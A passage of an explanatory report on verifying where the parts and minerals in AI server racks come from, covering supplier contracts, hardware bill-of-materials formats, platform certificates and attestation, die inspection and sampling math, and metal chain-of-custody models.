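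The three traces cost $7,000 in all. Checking the answers might multiply that by 20, to $140,000, which is still less than 1% of the $21 million needed to question everyone in four tiers.

A defence contractor building a custom rack might have to trace the same capacitors further, because the legal minimum in step one overrides the stopping rule in step five. The defence rules on Chinese tantalum will tighten on January 1, 2027, but American miners and processors are not ready to replace it, according to *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as US industry struggles* (Scheyder and Renshaw, 2026). The contractor might therefore find Chinese tantalum and have nothing else to buy. It would still need the trace to apply for a waiver, and would have to show that it had looked for alternatives, according to *Trump orders tightening of defense supply chain waiver rules* (Renshaw, 2026).

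### Stockpiles, second sources, testing and redesign

Tracing only provides information, and a buyer may get more protection by spending the money on something else. The alternatives work against different dangers:

| | Shortage | Tampering | Abuse at a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Helps until the stock runs out | No help | No help |
| Second source | Helps if the two sources are independent | Limits how many machines are affected | Helps only if the buyer traces both |
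| Testing | No help | Finds some altered parts | No help |
| Redesign | Can remove the scarce part | Can remove the risky part | Can remove the mineral |

Stockpiling parts is the simplest way to handle a short interruption in supply, and the buyer doesn't need to know what caused the interruption. According to Lund's presentation, which draws on interviews with 35 experts, companies experience a disruption of one to two months every 3.7 years on average. Two months of spare fans, pumps and power supplies would cover most of that. But an operator has little use for glass cloth, so to protect itself against a shortage of it, the operator would have to stockpile finished racks, which are expensive and soon out of date. Stockpiling also doesn't help if someone has tampered with a part, because the spares would have the same problem.

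Without some tracing, a buyer can overestimate how much a second supplier reduces its risk. Suppose each of two power-supply makers has a 5% chance of a long stoppage in a given year. If the causes are independent, both will stop in only 0.25% of years. But if they buy their transistors from the same company, and its stoppages account for four of the five percentage points, both will stop in about 4% of years. The buyer would have paid to approve a second supplier and reduced its risk only from 5% to 4%. It can discover this from the name of each maker's transistor supplier, without full supplier lists.

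Legal bans can also make a second source harder to find. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China* (2026) warns that the chip ban could significantly reduce the number of companies the government can buy from.

Testing examines the part itself, so it can work even if every supplier refuses to answer. But if one chip in a batch of 1,000 has been altered and the buyer tests 50, the buyer has only a 5% chance of testing the altered one. For a rare but very harmful change, tracing the controller's firmware loader may therefore be a better use of money than testing a few more chips. The FAR Council says such risks become much harder to find and deal with once a chip is inside a finished product, so the ODM is better placed to test than the operator.

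Redesign can remove the problem, but it is usually the most expensive choice. The FAR Council's figures imply a cost of about $50,000 for each company that has to replace a product it resells or uses, and about $1.3 million for each manufacturer that has to change its own product. Even if the second figure is several times too high, the actual cost would still pay for hundreds of supplier inquiries. Redesign makes sense when a trace has found a serious problem, or when suppliers of a critical part will not answer and the buyer can't accept the risk. An engineer who replaces tantalum capacitors with ceramic ones no longer has to trace the tantalum. The buyer still has to decide how far to trace the ceramic.

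## Getting provenance data from suppliers

A buyer has the most influence over a supplier just before signing the purchase contract, so that is the time to agree on provenance terms. The buyer first chooses which parts to trace and writes into the contract that the supplier must answer questions about their origin. It then requests the data in an agreed format, checks the replies and updates the record whenever a part changes. If the buyer waits until the racks arrive to ask which foundry made a voltage regulator, the supplier has no obligation to answer.

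### Terms for the purchase contract

*A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, leaves the choice of contract clauses to future work. A buyer therefore has to write its own, starting with a schedule of the parts it cares about and the facts it wants for each.

A flow-down clause requires the OEM to ask the ODM the same questions, and the ODM to ask its own suppliers. The operator can enforce the clause only against the OEM. OEMs resist because they could be in breach if a company they do not control refuses to answer. One compromise is to require the OEM only to pass the questions on and report which company did not answer. If the operator learns that a distributor refused, it can approach the chip designer directly.

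Audit rights let the buyer check a supplier's answers by inspecting its records and factories. An ODM that builds servers for competing customers in the same plant will not want one customer's staff to see another's orders, prices or unreleased designs. It is more likely to accept an independent auditor who reads the purchasing records and tells the buyer only whether they support the ODM's answer. The OEM's consent does not give the buyer access to the ODM's records, so the flow-down clause has to cover audits too.

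A supplier sends a part-change notice to warn the buyer before parts from a new source arrive. The contract should list the events that require a notice, such as a new foundry, packaging site, firmware loader or owner. The list should also include a switch between two factories that the supplier has already approved, because the part number stays the same and the supplier may not consider the switch a change.

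Suppliers resist giving advance notice of part substitutions because they substitute parts to keep production running. If a board has 200 part numbers and each gets a new source every two years on average, the buyer would receive 100 notices a year for that board, and the ODM might have to wait for someone to read them. If advance notice covered only ten critical parts, the buyer would receive five a year. For the other 190, the ODM could send a batch record with each delivery.

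For directed sourcing, the OEM's contract with the ODM should name the part, its maker and the approved factory, and forbid substitutes without the OEM's consent. The ODM will resist losing its markup and its freedom to swap the part during a shortage. The OEM can require origin data in its own agreement with the part's maker.

### Asking for a parts list instead of a certificate

A supplier may offer to certify that its product contains nothing from a banned company. CISA points out that such a statement is useful only for a specific point in time, because governments keep amending their lists. If the US government banned another foundry in 2028, a buyer that had collected foundry names could search its records the same day, while a buyer with only certificates would have to ask every supplier again.

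CISA's framework is a voluntary format for those names. A working group that included Amazon, Dell, HP, Microsoft, Qualcomm and several government agencies developed it. It has 47 fields in seven groups:

- header information, such as the product, the author of the list and its date;
- details of the finished product, such as its version;
- company names, including the assembler, chip manufacturer and packager;
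- locations of headquarters and factories;
- part information, such as part numbers and descriptions;
- technical details of each part;
- production details, such as quantity, lead time and lot number.

Each assembly has its own parts list, and part numbers link the lists. An AI rack's list would include the compute tray, the tray's list would include the superchip board, and the board's list would include the regulator. If the OEM supplies only the rack's list, the regulator will not appear in it.

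CISA matches the fields to three purposes: complying with rules, assessing security and assessing availability. It marks the lot number as relevant only to availability. That is a mistake for chips that come from more than one foundry, since the lot number may be the only clue to which foundry made each chip. A buyer who wants the list for compliance or security should ask for the lot number anyway.

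Few companies seem to produce these lists yet. The FAR Council cited low use as a reason for leaving them out of its proposed chip rule. Sayari's *Securing the $10 Trillion AI Supply Chain* (2026), a brief from a supply-chain data vendor, says the HBOM is the record most organisations are furthest from being able to produce. CISA itself said the format needed testing and wider industry agreement before companies could exchange lists smoothly. NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Recommendations*, an undated draft, proposes tax credits and grants for companies that sell electronics with traceable parts. It predicts that suppliers will object to the cost and worry about confidentiality.

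### A sample entry for a voltage regulator

The entry below uses CISA's field names, but the companies and values are invented.

| Field | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| fga_num | Part number of the board | BRD-2041 |
| comp_description | Description of the part | Voltage regulator, 12 V to 1 V |
| comp_manufacturer_pn | Maker's part number | EP-4821 |
| comp_supplier | Chip designer | Example Power |
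| comp_manufacturer | Foundry and plant | Example Foundry, Fab 2 |
| comp_mfg_loc_code | Region of the foundry | TW-HSZ (Hsinchu, Taiwan) |
| assy_and_test_supplier | Packager | Example Packaging |
| assy_and_test_loc_code | Region of the packager | MY-07 (Penang, Malaysia) |
| technology_node | Process, in nanometres | 180 |
| quantity | Number on each board | 16 |
| supplier_sourced_pctg | Share from this source | 0.6 |
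| leadtimes | Delivery time in days | 112 |
| comp_datecode | Date code or lot number | 260406 |

The other 40% of these regulators come from elsewhere, so the board needs a second entry for that source. A buyer who received only the first entry might conclude that every regulator was Taiwanese.

The supplier field can also cause confusion. In CISA's example of a chip made by an outside foundry, this field lists the company that sells the chip under its own name. But CISA defines the field as the supplier when the buyer did not purchase directly from the original maker, which could mean a distributor. If a chip is bought through a distributor, there are three companies to record (the distributor, the designer and the foundry) but only two fields. The buyer and supplier should agree on an extra field for the distributor before anyone fills in the list.

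Buyers will also need to add fields for the evidence behind an entry, the foundry's owner, and the smelter that supplied a metal, because the framework has none for these. It covers the firmware's provider but not its provenance, so for a management controller the buyer would have to add the company and site that loaded the firmware.

Buyers also need to standardize company and part names before they can compare lists. CISA gives the example of the packaging company ASE, which also appears as ASE Technology Holding Co and Advanced Semiconductor Engineering. Samsung's 64-gigabyte DDR4 memory has 21 part numbers. Without common identifiers, a search for one version of a name can miss the others, and a buyer could count one packager as three independent suppliers. NIST recommends global identifiers for companies and parts, but CISA warns that existing company registers leave out many small and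 foreign component makers.

### The AI Provider Traceability Standard

In March 2026 Tech Against Trafficking, a coalition that includes technology companies, published the AI Provider Traceability Standard. According to Sayari's summary, it requires AI providers and their supply-chain partners to keep five types of record and be able to transfer them:

| Record | What it contains | Example for the regulator |
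|---|---|---|
| Company (Digital Corporate Record) | Legal entity, owners, controllers and identifiers | The foundry's parent company |
| Facility (Digital Facility Record) | Location, certifications and any links to state-owned or restricted companies | The address of Fab 2 |
| Parts list (HBOM or Digital Product Passport) | Components, linked to origin and compliance data | The entry above |
| Events (Digital Traceability Event) | Dated purchases, configuration changes and decommissioning | The replacement of a board during a repair |
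| Conformity (Digital Conformity Credential) | A machine-readable statement that a facility meets requirements | An auditor's certificate for Fab 2 |

The company and conformity records cover ownership and evidence, two of the gaps in CISA's format. The event records show what happened to the hardware after someone compiled the parts list.

The standard uses existing conventions, including EPCIS (ISO 19987), an international format for supply-chain events. The *UN Transparency Protocol*, from the United Nations trade standards body UN/CEFACT, has event and conformity records with the same names as those in the standard. UN/CEFACT's *Related Standards and Initiatives* describes the protocol's event record as a simplified version of EPCIS, so a supplier that already keeps records in this form should have less to convert. The protocol's transformation events, in which inputs become something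 new, could help a regulator link a wafer lot to the packaged chips made from it. Its aggregation events, in which items are grouped together, could record which chips went into a shipping carton.

Microsoft helped develop the standard, according to Sayari's *$10T Supply Chain* (2026), a page for an April webinar with a Microsoft speaker. Sayari calls the standard a "new industry baseline" but names no company that has adopted it. Microsoft's involvement makes adoption by a large cloud buyer more likely, but it doesn't show that Microsoft can meet the standard. A server buyer should ask its OEM which of the five records it can supply today.

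Sayari also says the standard only requires companies to connect data they already have. That is too optimistic for a server, because the data may belong to a chip designer that refuses to share it. A common format won't make the designer share it, but it can reduce the work for suppliers who are willing to answer, which matters because Sayari reports that repeated questionnaires lead to fewer and poorer replies.

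### Answering without naming the supplier

A chip designer that will not tell an OEM which foundry it uses may still agree to tell a third party, such as an audit firm. That firm could check whether the foundry is on a banned list and give the OEM the result without naming the foundry. It could also warn the OEM if two competing designers of regulator chips use the same foundry.

Every company involved has to trust the third party with its secrets, and a breach could expose many companies' suppliers at once. A federated system reduces this risk by keeping each company's data on its own computers and running the analysis there. The World Economic Forum's *Harnessing Data and Intelligence for Collective Advantage* (2026) describes such a system, the Global Data Partnership Against Forced Labour, which launched in 2025. It links worker grievances, labour inspections, recruitment records and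 migration data. These can help detect abuse but can't identify the foundry that made a chip, so a similar system for tracing servers would need different data and chip companies willing to take part.

Selective disclosure lets a supplier reveal part of a signed record and hide the rest. Suppose an auditor confirms a voltage regulator's foundry, country and owner. The auditor adds a different random number to each entry, computes a hash of each result and signs the list of hashes. The designer sends the OEM the signed list with the country and its random number. The OEM computes the hash for the country and finds it on the list, which confirms that the auditor approved that entry. The OEM cannot find the foundry's name by hashing the name of every known foundry and looking for a match, because it does not have the random number for that entry.

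The facts the designer does reveal can still identify the foundry. If only one foundry in a country makes that type of chip, naming the country is enough. The designer could reveal only that the foundry is not on a banned list, but then the OEM could not check the foundry against a new list later.

### Microsoft's shared ledger

A shared ledger is a record that several companies can write to and none can secretly alter. Rhodes's *Supply Chain Transformation* describes one that Microsoft built for its cloud hardware with the consultancy Accenture and eight supply partners. Each component has a digital record linked to its transactions and documents, including purchase orders and invoices. Microsoft paid to set up the system.

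The undated post names six of the partners: the distributor Arrow, the server companies Lenovo, Wiwynn and ZT Systems, and the memory makers Micron and SK hynix. None of them mines or refines raw materials. Microsoft says the ledger has uncovered tens of millions of dollars in hidden costs and improved the tracing of individual items, but gives no breakdown. Tracing from the mine to the datacenter was still a goal, and a ZT Systems executive listed component-level tracking throughout the chain among future uses. The post is therefore good evidence that a large buyer can get its closer suppliers to share records, but not that Microsoft can trace a server's materials.

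A ledger cannot correct data that was false when someone entered it. If a packager records a Chinese wafer as Taiwanese, every member will see the same false origin, and the agreement between their copies may make it look more reliable than it is. The ledger also cannot show whether a physical chip is the one in the record. Someone could put a genuine chip's serial number on a counterfeit, which would then appear to have the genuine chip's history.

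A shared ledger makes some false entries easier to catch. Suppose a designer records selling a distributor 10,000 regulators from one lot, and the distributor records selling 12,000 from that lot. Either at least one of the counts is wrong, or at least 2,000 of the regulators came from somewhere else. The comparison works only if both companies use the ledger, and it fails if they agree on a false number.

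A ledger can also expose information that an ODM wants to hide from its customers, because purchase orders and invoices show who buys from whom and at what price. The members therefore have to agree on who can see each record. But if the ODM hides the name of its regulator supplier, the buyer still can't tell where the regulator came from.

### What illumination tools can infer

Supply-chain illumination tools work without the supplier's permission. They combine customs records, company registers, ownership data and sanctions lists to infer who supplies whom. If customs records show that a capacitor maker ships to a board factory and that the factory ships to an ODM, a tool might list the capacitor maker as one of the ODM's sub-tier suppliers.

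That is a reasonable guess, but the board factory may use those capacitors only in products for another customer. Two companies with similar names can also produce a false link. Sayari, which sells this kind of software, acknowledges that a search without a list of the product's materials can turn up millions of possible relationships, many of them false.

Other links never appear in customs records, such as a foundry's shipments of wafers to a packager in the same country. The records may also list a distributor as the buyer of a chip that ends up in someone else's server. American data has a further gap, because chips usually travel by air, and air cargo manifests, unlike most ship manifests, are not public. The Air Force's accuracy figures for three such tools do not establish how many links the tools miss, because a tool could be right about most of the links it finds and still overlook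 many others.

The tools are better at finding owners than at tracing parts. A supplier might not know that a Chinese company has bought one of its vendors, but a company register could show the sale. The tools can also help a buyer decide what to ask. If a tool links a board factory to a capacitor maker that the factory left off its parts list, the buyer can ask whether the servers it is buying contain those capacitors.

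Sayari argues that inferred maps will not satisfy American customs officers enforcing the forced-labour law. This is probably right, because an inferred link cannot document where a particular shipment's aluminium came from. But Sayari's slogan that "self-reported data isn't evidence" is too strong. Supplier reports are weak evidence until someone checks them, though they are often the only place to start. Sayari itself recommends full material declarations, which its webinar page defines as supplier-reported lists of everything in a product.

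### Signs of a poor reply

Identical answers for different products are a common warning sign. If an ODM sends the same list of factories for a power supply and a superchip board, the list probably covers the whole company rather than either product. The answers could still be right if the same plants make both, so the buyer should ask for one lot number from each product and the purchasing records for that lot.

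Other signs are easy to spot in a spreadsheet:

- the factory address is an office or the company's headquarters;
- a distributor appears as the manufacturer;
- the foundry listed for a chip only packages chips;
- the shares from different sources do not add up to 100%;
- the list has fewer chips than the board;
- the names and dates have not changed since a merger or factory closure;
- every field is complete down to the mine, with no source for any of it.

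An honest reply from a supplier usually has gaps. A supplier that writes "unknown" for the origin of the quartz in a chip gives the buyer more useful information than one that writes "USA" only because the chip's designer is American. The buyer should accept "unknown" as an answer, ask who might know, and record when it asked.

The buyer can also ask about a few parts whose origin it already knows. For example, NVIDIA has said that Amphenol makes the copper cable cartridges for Vera Rubin racks in Vietnam, so the buyer could ask the supplier where they are made. A supplier that guesses correctly half the time would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five such questions right. The supplier may have looked up the easy answers, so passing this test does not prove the others, but failing is a good reason to use the audit clause. The buyer would then need cryptographic or physical checks to find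 out whether the part itself matches the reply.

### Keeping the record current

CISA's format describes a product at the time of sale, and CISA suggests that a new list may be reasonable when the vendor changes the product's version. Servers need more frequent updates, because the ODM can change the source of a voltage regulator without changing the server's version. The part-change notices and batch records required by the contract should cover these changes.

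When a supplier gives notice of a change, the buyer should add a new entry with a start date and keep the old one. Suppose Example Power moves production of its regulator from Fab 2 to Fab 5 in July. Racks built in June still contain chips from Fab 2, so overwriting the entry would make their record wrong. The buyer also has to link each rack's serial number to the version of the parts list that applied when the factory built it. If a fault or a ban later affected Fab 2, the buyer could then find the June racks without opening the others.

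A chip may also spend months in a warehouse before anyone puts it on a board, so the date of the move is only a rough guide. Some racks built in August could still have chips from Fab 2, and the lot numbers would identify which ones. Repairs cause the same problem on a smaller scale because they can put an older board in a newer rack, so the record for an August rack also needs the serial number of any spare board from June.

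## Checking the claimed origin of electronic parts

A supplier's reply may not match the delivered server, so a buyer also has to check the hardware. Software can compare a server with its factory's signed records and test the cryptographic keys inside some of its chips. These checks do no damage, so a buyer can run them on every machine. A laboratory can examine the part itself, but this is slow and often destroys it, so most buyers can inspect only a sample.

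### The factory's signed parts list

A platform certificate is a digitally signed list of a server's parts. It is tied to one Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server's motherboard that stores cryptographic keys. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried out platform certificates on laptops and on servers from Dell, HPE and Intel in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34).

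The process starts in the factory:

1. The TPM's maker gives each chip a unique pair of keys and signs a certificate for the public one. The private key stays inside the chip.
2. The server maker assembles the server and runs software that reads the manufacturer, model and serial number of each part it can detect.
3. The software adds the identity of the TPM's own certificate to the list.
4. The server maker, or a company acting for it, signs the list.

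The buyer then checks the delivered machine:

1. An administrator reads the certificate from the server's storage or downloads it from a web portal.
2. A verification tool checks the signature against the signer's root certificate, which the buyer already trusts.
3. The tool checks that the TPM in the machine is the one the certificate names.
4. The tool scans the server's parts and compares them with the list.

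If someone swapped a memory module during shipping, the last step would show a different serial number. The TPM check prevents a simpler fraud, in which someone ships an altered server with a valid certificate copied from another machine. Intel's tool checks the TPM by matching the serial number of its key. Dell's server tool also sends a challenge to the server's management controller, which can answer correctly only if it holds the right private key. That key never leaves the chip, so a fraudster can't copy it along with the certificate.

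### Parts that the scan misses

Intel's version of this system is called Transparent Supply Chain. Lenovo offered it on its ThinkSystem servers and compiled three lists for each machine. The equipment that assembled the motherboard recorded every component, down to the resistors, with its part number and source. Workers scanned the barcodes of the parts they added to the server. An Intel program then read whatever it could from the finished machine and tied the result to the TPM. Intel signed the data and posted it on a portal for the customer.

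Software can recheck only what it can read from the finished machine. According to Diamond and colleagues, Intel's tool scans components including the motherboard, processor, memory modules, power supplies, drives and network devices. A simple voltage regulator has no serial number for software to read. It would appear in the motherboard list, but if someone replaced it after the server left the factory, the scan would still pass. Even a part that reports a serial number may not be safe, because an attacker who can rewrite the number can make a substitute match the list.

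The certificate, like a shared ledger, repeats any mistake in the original entry. If a distributor sold the ODM counterfeit regulators, the factory would record them under the genuine part number, and every later check would pass. Diamond and colleagues limit their guide to a single transaction between an OEM and its customer, and to monitoring afterwards. A matching certificate therefore shows that a memory module is the one the factory recorded, but not where its maker got the dies or who refined the copper in it.

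The evidence that the comparison works is also fairly thin. The NIST team gave Intel's tool the parts file for a different machine and then the wrong certificate, and both checks failed, as they should have. In another test, the team changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring system detected the change. Diamond and colleagues say they did not run a red-team exercise, in which skilled testers play the attacker. Their results show that the tools catch a plain mismatch, but not how often they would catch someone trying to fool them.

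Repairs create mismatches too. After an authorised repair, the owner can issue a "delta" certificate that records the new part and refers to the original certificate. The manufacturer signs the original but the owner generally signs the delta, so anyone who buys the server second-hand has to trust the previous owner as well as the manufacturer. For Dell servers, Dell's technicians instead generate a new parts list in the field, and Dell signs it.

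Platform certificates are less widely available for AI servers than these examples suggest. Lenovo had withdrawn the Intel service from marketing for its servers by October 2024. Lenovo's compatibility table marks some older servers as supported, but none in its "GPU Rich" group. Intel still described the service on its website in June 2026, but Meta, the customer featured there, uses it for employees' devices. An operator buying AI racks should ask whether each compute tray and switch tray comes with its own certificate, and which parts it covers.

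### Keys inside drives, controllers and accelerators

A part with its own private key is harder to replace unnoticed than one that only reports a serial number. In the NIST project, Seagate supplied three hard drives that had keys and certificates installed at the factory. The server sends a drive a new challenge, the drive signs it, and the server checks the signature with the drive's public key. Because the challenge changes each time, a substitute drive cannot pass the check by replaying an old signature.

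The drive can also sign a report of its firmware, a process called attestation. The report contains hashes of the firmware, which the buyer needs to compare with values from the manufacturer to check that the drive is running the version the manufacturer released. Seagate gave those values to the NIST team directly. A more general solution is a reference integrity manifest, which the white paper *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023) describes as a file with a hash for each file in a software package.

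Diamond and colleagues named two standards that could extend these checks to more parts. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) secures communication with components inside a server. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) suits small chips that have no TPM. A chip with DICE derives a key from a built-in secret and a hash of the first firmware it loads. If someone alters that firmware, the chip derives a different key and can no longer give the expected signature. This would be useful for a management controller, where the main worry is who loaded the firmware.

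NVIDIA has put a unique key in each of its datacenter GPUs since the Hopper generation, and the GPUs can sign a report of their firmware and settings. Caliptra, an open-source design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, gives chip designers a ready-made block for the same purpose. This attestation can confirm that a GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware, but not which plant made its dies or who made the memory in its package.

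AMD offers a service that provides some of this missing history. The customer scans a barcode or enters a processor's serial number, and AMD returns a signed hardware bill of materials for that device. The record includes the manufacturing lot, the wafer, the die's position on the wafer and the location of the fab. The service can also check whether a record the customer already has came from AMD and is unaltered.

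The signed record is far more specific than a country-of-origin label. AMD processors of the same model can come from different foundries and packaging plants, and the record narrows down where an individual processor was made. A large customer has good reason to ask NVIDIA for a similar record, because it could show which plant made the GPU dies and which company made the memory, both of which are missing from the Vera Rubin parts list.

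AMD says its records run from design hand-off to finished silicon, and they will initially cover only its own chips. The records would not show who grew the silicon crystal or made the resin film in the package. The signature proves only that AMD issued the record, so the buyer still has to trust AMD's account of its factories. *Silicon Provenance* (2026), a summary by the industry association SEMI of a talk by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna, recommends third-party audits so that the data is not just the company's own claim.

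The buyer also has to check that the record belongs to the chip in the server, because a counterfeit may carry a genuine serial number. It is safer to have software read the identifier from the running processor and compare it with the label.

### X-rays, opened packages and electrical tests

A laboratory can inspect a part without relying on the factory's records, but it usually needs a genuine reference to compare the part with, such as a known good chip, an image or the design file. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that interpreting inspection images without a trusted baseline is subjective and prone to error.

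| Test | What it can reveal | What happens to the part |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Wrong die size, wrong or missing wires, cracks | Normally survives |
| Electrical test | Faults, signs of wear, some substitutions | Normally survives, though some stress tests age it |
| Opening the package | Markings and layout on the die | Usually unusable afterwards |
| Removing layers and imaging the die | Added or replaced circuits | Destroyed |

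An X-ray can show that a package contains the wrong die or the wrong type of connecting wire. *An Overview of Non-Destructive Testing Methods for Integrated Circuit Packaging Inspection* puts the finest resolution at about one micrometre, which is enough for wires but much too coarse for the transistors on a modern chip. Stacked chips, such as the memory in a GPU package, are hard to inspect with a flat X-ray because the layers overlap in the image. According to *Recent Progress in Structural Integrity Evaluation of Microelectronic Packaging*, X-ray tomography works better because it rotates the part and combines views from many angles. Tomography fine enough to check a chip's circuits currently needs a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

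Electrical tests are quicker. A functional test gives the chip inputs and checks its outputs, which will catch a chip that does the wrong job. It can miss a substitute that behaves normally, or a malicious circuit that stays inactive until a rare trigger. Other tests measure properties that change as a chip ages, such as leakage current or timing. These can help find used chips resold as new, but a genuine chip that has aged in storage or service may look similar.

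Opening the package exposes the die, which may carry the designer's name and a design number. These markings can identify a Monolithic Power regulator, for example, but perhaps not which of the company's foundries made it. An analyst with samples from each foundry could look for differences in the layout or layers, but these may be slight because the foundries all use Monolithic Power's own process. The lot number and the designer's production records would then be better evidence than an image of the die.

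Inspecting the die is even less useful for tracing its raw materials. Purified silicon looks the same whichever quarry the quartz came from, and the tests that can link some minerals to a region work on ore, not on finished chips.

### Error rates in published studies

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed published test of die imaging. It used four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, with a total of 3.4 million cells, the small blocks of circuitry that carry out logic. One team made ten changes to the design file of each chip. The other team milled and etched the chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and searched for places where the image and the file differed.

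| Chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes (93%). Only about 0.015% of cells triggered false alarms, but there were so many cells that most alerts were false. On the 28-nanometre chip, seven alerts were real and 360 were false, so a person would have had to check about 50 places for each change found. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* attributes some of the difficulty to dirt, since a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip.

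The researchers altered the files rather than the chips, so the 93% measures how well they could spot a difference, not their chance of catching a change made by a real attacker. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better method and missed none of the original changes. But they also found cells that do different jobs and look identical in the images. An attacker who knew this could choose a change that the inspection would miss.

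The method would also be very hard to apply to a GPU. Imaging just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, imaging an 800-square-millimetre die, roughly the size of a large GPU die, would take almost three and a half years with one microscope. Faster microscopes would help, but a 3-nanometre chip would also need sharper images. And the buyer would need NVIDIA's design files, which it is very unlikely to get.

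Studies of electrical tests tend to use few chips. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik, 2023) describes a test that sends signals of many frequencies into a circuit board's power wiring and measures the reflections, which depend partly on the chip. The researchers measured 12 genuine microcontrollers of one type and 10 of another, then aged one chip of each type by running it at too high a voltage for 216 hours, to imitate a recycled part. Both aged chips stood out from the genuine ones.

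Catching two recycled chips out of two is weak evidence of the method's accuracy, because a test that catches only 22% of recycled chips would still catch both about 5% of the time. The study also used its genuine chips to define the normal range, so it cannot show how often the method would reject other genuine chips. *PDNPulse* (2022) describes a related test for assembled boards, tried on five boards of each of two types. The test could distinguish counterfeit chips from genuine ones, but on one type of board a single cut-off produced both false alarms and misses.

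Both methods leave the part intact, so they are worth developing for buyers who need to check many parts. But neither study gives an error rate that a buyer could safely put in a contract.

### How many parts to test

Destroying a part to inspect it means that the buyer has to judge the rest of the lot from a sample. If a share *f* of a large lot is substituted and the buyer tests *n* randomly chosen parts with a perfect test, the chance of finding at least one substitute is:

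1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the parts in a lot are substitutes, a buyer who tests 59 parts has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^59) of finding at least one substitute. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer has to test 299 parts.

| Share of the lot substituted | Chance of finding one with 59 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 is therefore reasonable if the buyer only wants to rule out a badly contaminated lot, but it is a poor way to find a few altered chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same point about a dishonest foundry that alters only part of a batch, since destructive tests on a few chips would not show that the others are unaltered. Even 299 clean results from a lot of 100,000 regulators are consistent with several hundred substitutes in the lot.

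The value of the part also limits how many a buyer can destroy for testing. A buyer could afford to destroy 299 cheap regulators, but 299 GPUs would fill more than four Vera Rubin racks. Thummala and colleagues say X-ray tomography and taking a chip apart require days to weeks per device. At two days each, testing 299 chips on one laboratory bench would take about 600 days.

Inspectors can reduce the work by screening many parts with a test that leaves them intact and opening only the suspicious ones. Thummala and colleagues propose such a test, which measures a chip's power consumption as it runs a standard program. A model learns the pattern from genuine chips and flags any chip that differs.

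Suppose such a test catches 80% of substitutes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine parts. If 1% of the lot is substituted, each part has a 0.8% chance of being a substitute that the test catches, so the buyer would have to screen 373 parts for a 95% chance of flagging at least one substitute. On average, the test would flag about three substitutes and four genuine parts, so the laboratory would open about seven chips instead of 299.

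The genuine chips used for comparison should come directly from the designer or an authorised distributor. If the buyer took the comparison chips from the suspect lot and the whole lot was counterfeit, the model would learn to treat the counterfeits' behaviour as normal.

The buyer also has to draw the sample from the whole lot. Suppose 100 reels of regulators arrive and one reel is entirely counterfeit, so 1% of the lot is bad. Testing 300 regulators from a single randomly chosen reel would give only a 1% chance of finding the counterfeits. Testing three from every reel would also take 300 tests, but it would be certain to find them if the test made no mistakes.

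## Tracing metals and minerals to the smelter and the mine

A tantalum capacitor may carry a lot number that identifies its maker, and the maker may know which batch of tantalum powder it used. Lot numbers usually can't trace the metal further back, because smelters and refiners buy ore from many mines and melt or dissolve it together, so the metal they sell has no single mine of origin. Intel states in its *Conflict Minerals Report* for 2025 that nobody can determine a mineral's origin "with any certainty" after smelting.

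At this depth, the buyer therefore checks facilities instead of following items, asking which smelters could have supplied the metal and how each one chooses its ore. A few hundred smelters and refiners handle the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold that electronics companies use, far fewer than the mines that supply them or the component makers they supply. AMD's *Conflict Minerals Report* (2026) calls them the supply chain's "pinch point".

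### What a buyer can claim about mixed metal

A claim about a metal's origin depends on what the refiner mixed. *Aligning upstream and downstream agendas* (Merket, Elnour and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, defines four chain-of-custody models, which are rules for how much mixing a claim allows.

Suppose a refiner buys 100 tonnes of ore: 10 from mine A, 30 from mine B and 60 from mines nobody has checked. The buyer approves of A and B. Ignoring processing losses and assuming that all the ore is of equal quality, the models work like this:

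| Model | What the refiner does | Ore behind the claim | What the buyer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preservation | Processes mine A's ore alone | 10 tonnes | This metal came from mine A |
| Segregation | Mixes A and B, keeps the rest apart | 40 tonnes | This metal came from mine A or mine B |
| Mass balance | Mixes everything, counts what went in | 40 tonnes | The refiner bought this much approved ore |
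| Certificate trading | Mines sell certificates separately from the ore | 40 tonnes | Someone, somewhere, produced this much approved ore |

Under mass balance, a buyer could purchase the whole 40-tonne allowance and receive metal from only 16 tonnes of approved ore, because 60% of the mixture came from unchecked mines. That may be enough for a buyer who wants to reward better mines, but it does not help an importer comply with a ban. The American forced-labour law does not exempt goods that contain only a small share of banned material, so an importer could not use a mass-balance certificate to show that a rack's aluminium had no link to Xinjiang.

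Merket and colleagues find that mass balance is the most common model, particularly for copper, nickel, cobalt and other minerals that go through repeated processing. Companies mostly use identity preservation only in the first stages after the mine or in small pilots, such as one in which Rio Tinto linked drinks cans to a particular batch of aluminium. A supplier who offers "responsibly sourced" copper for a rack's power bars is therefore probably describing the refiner's accounts, not the copper in the bars.

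### The conflict-minerals rule and smelter audits

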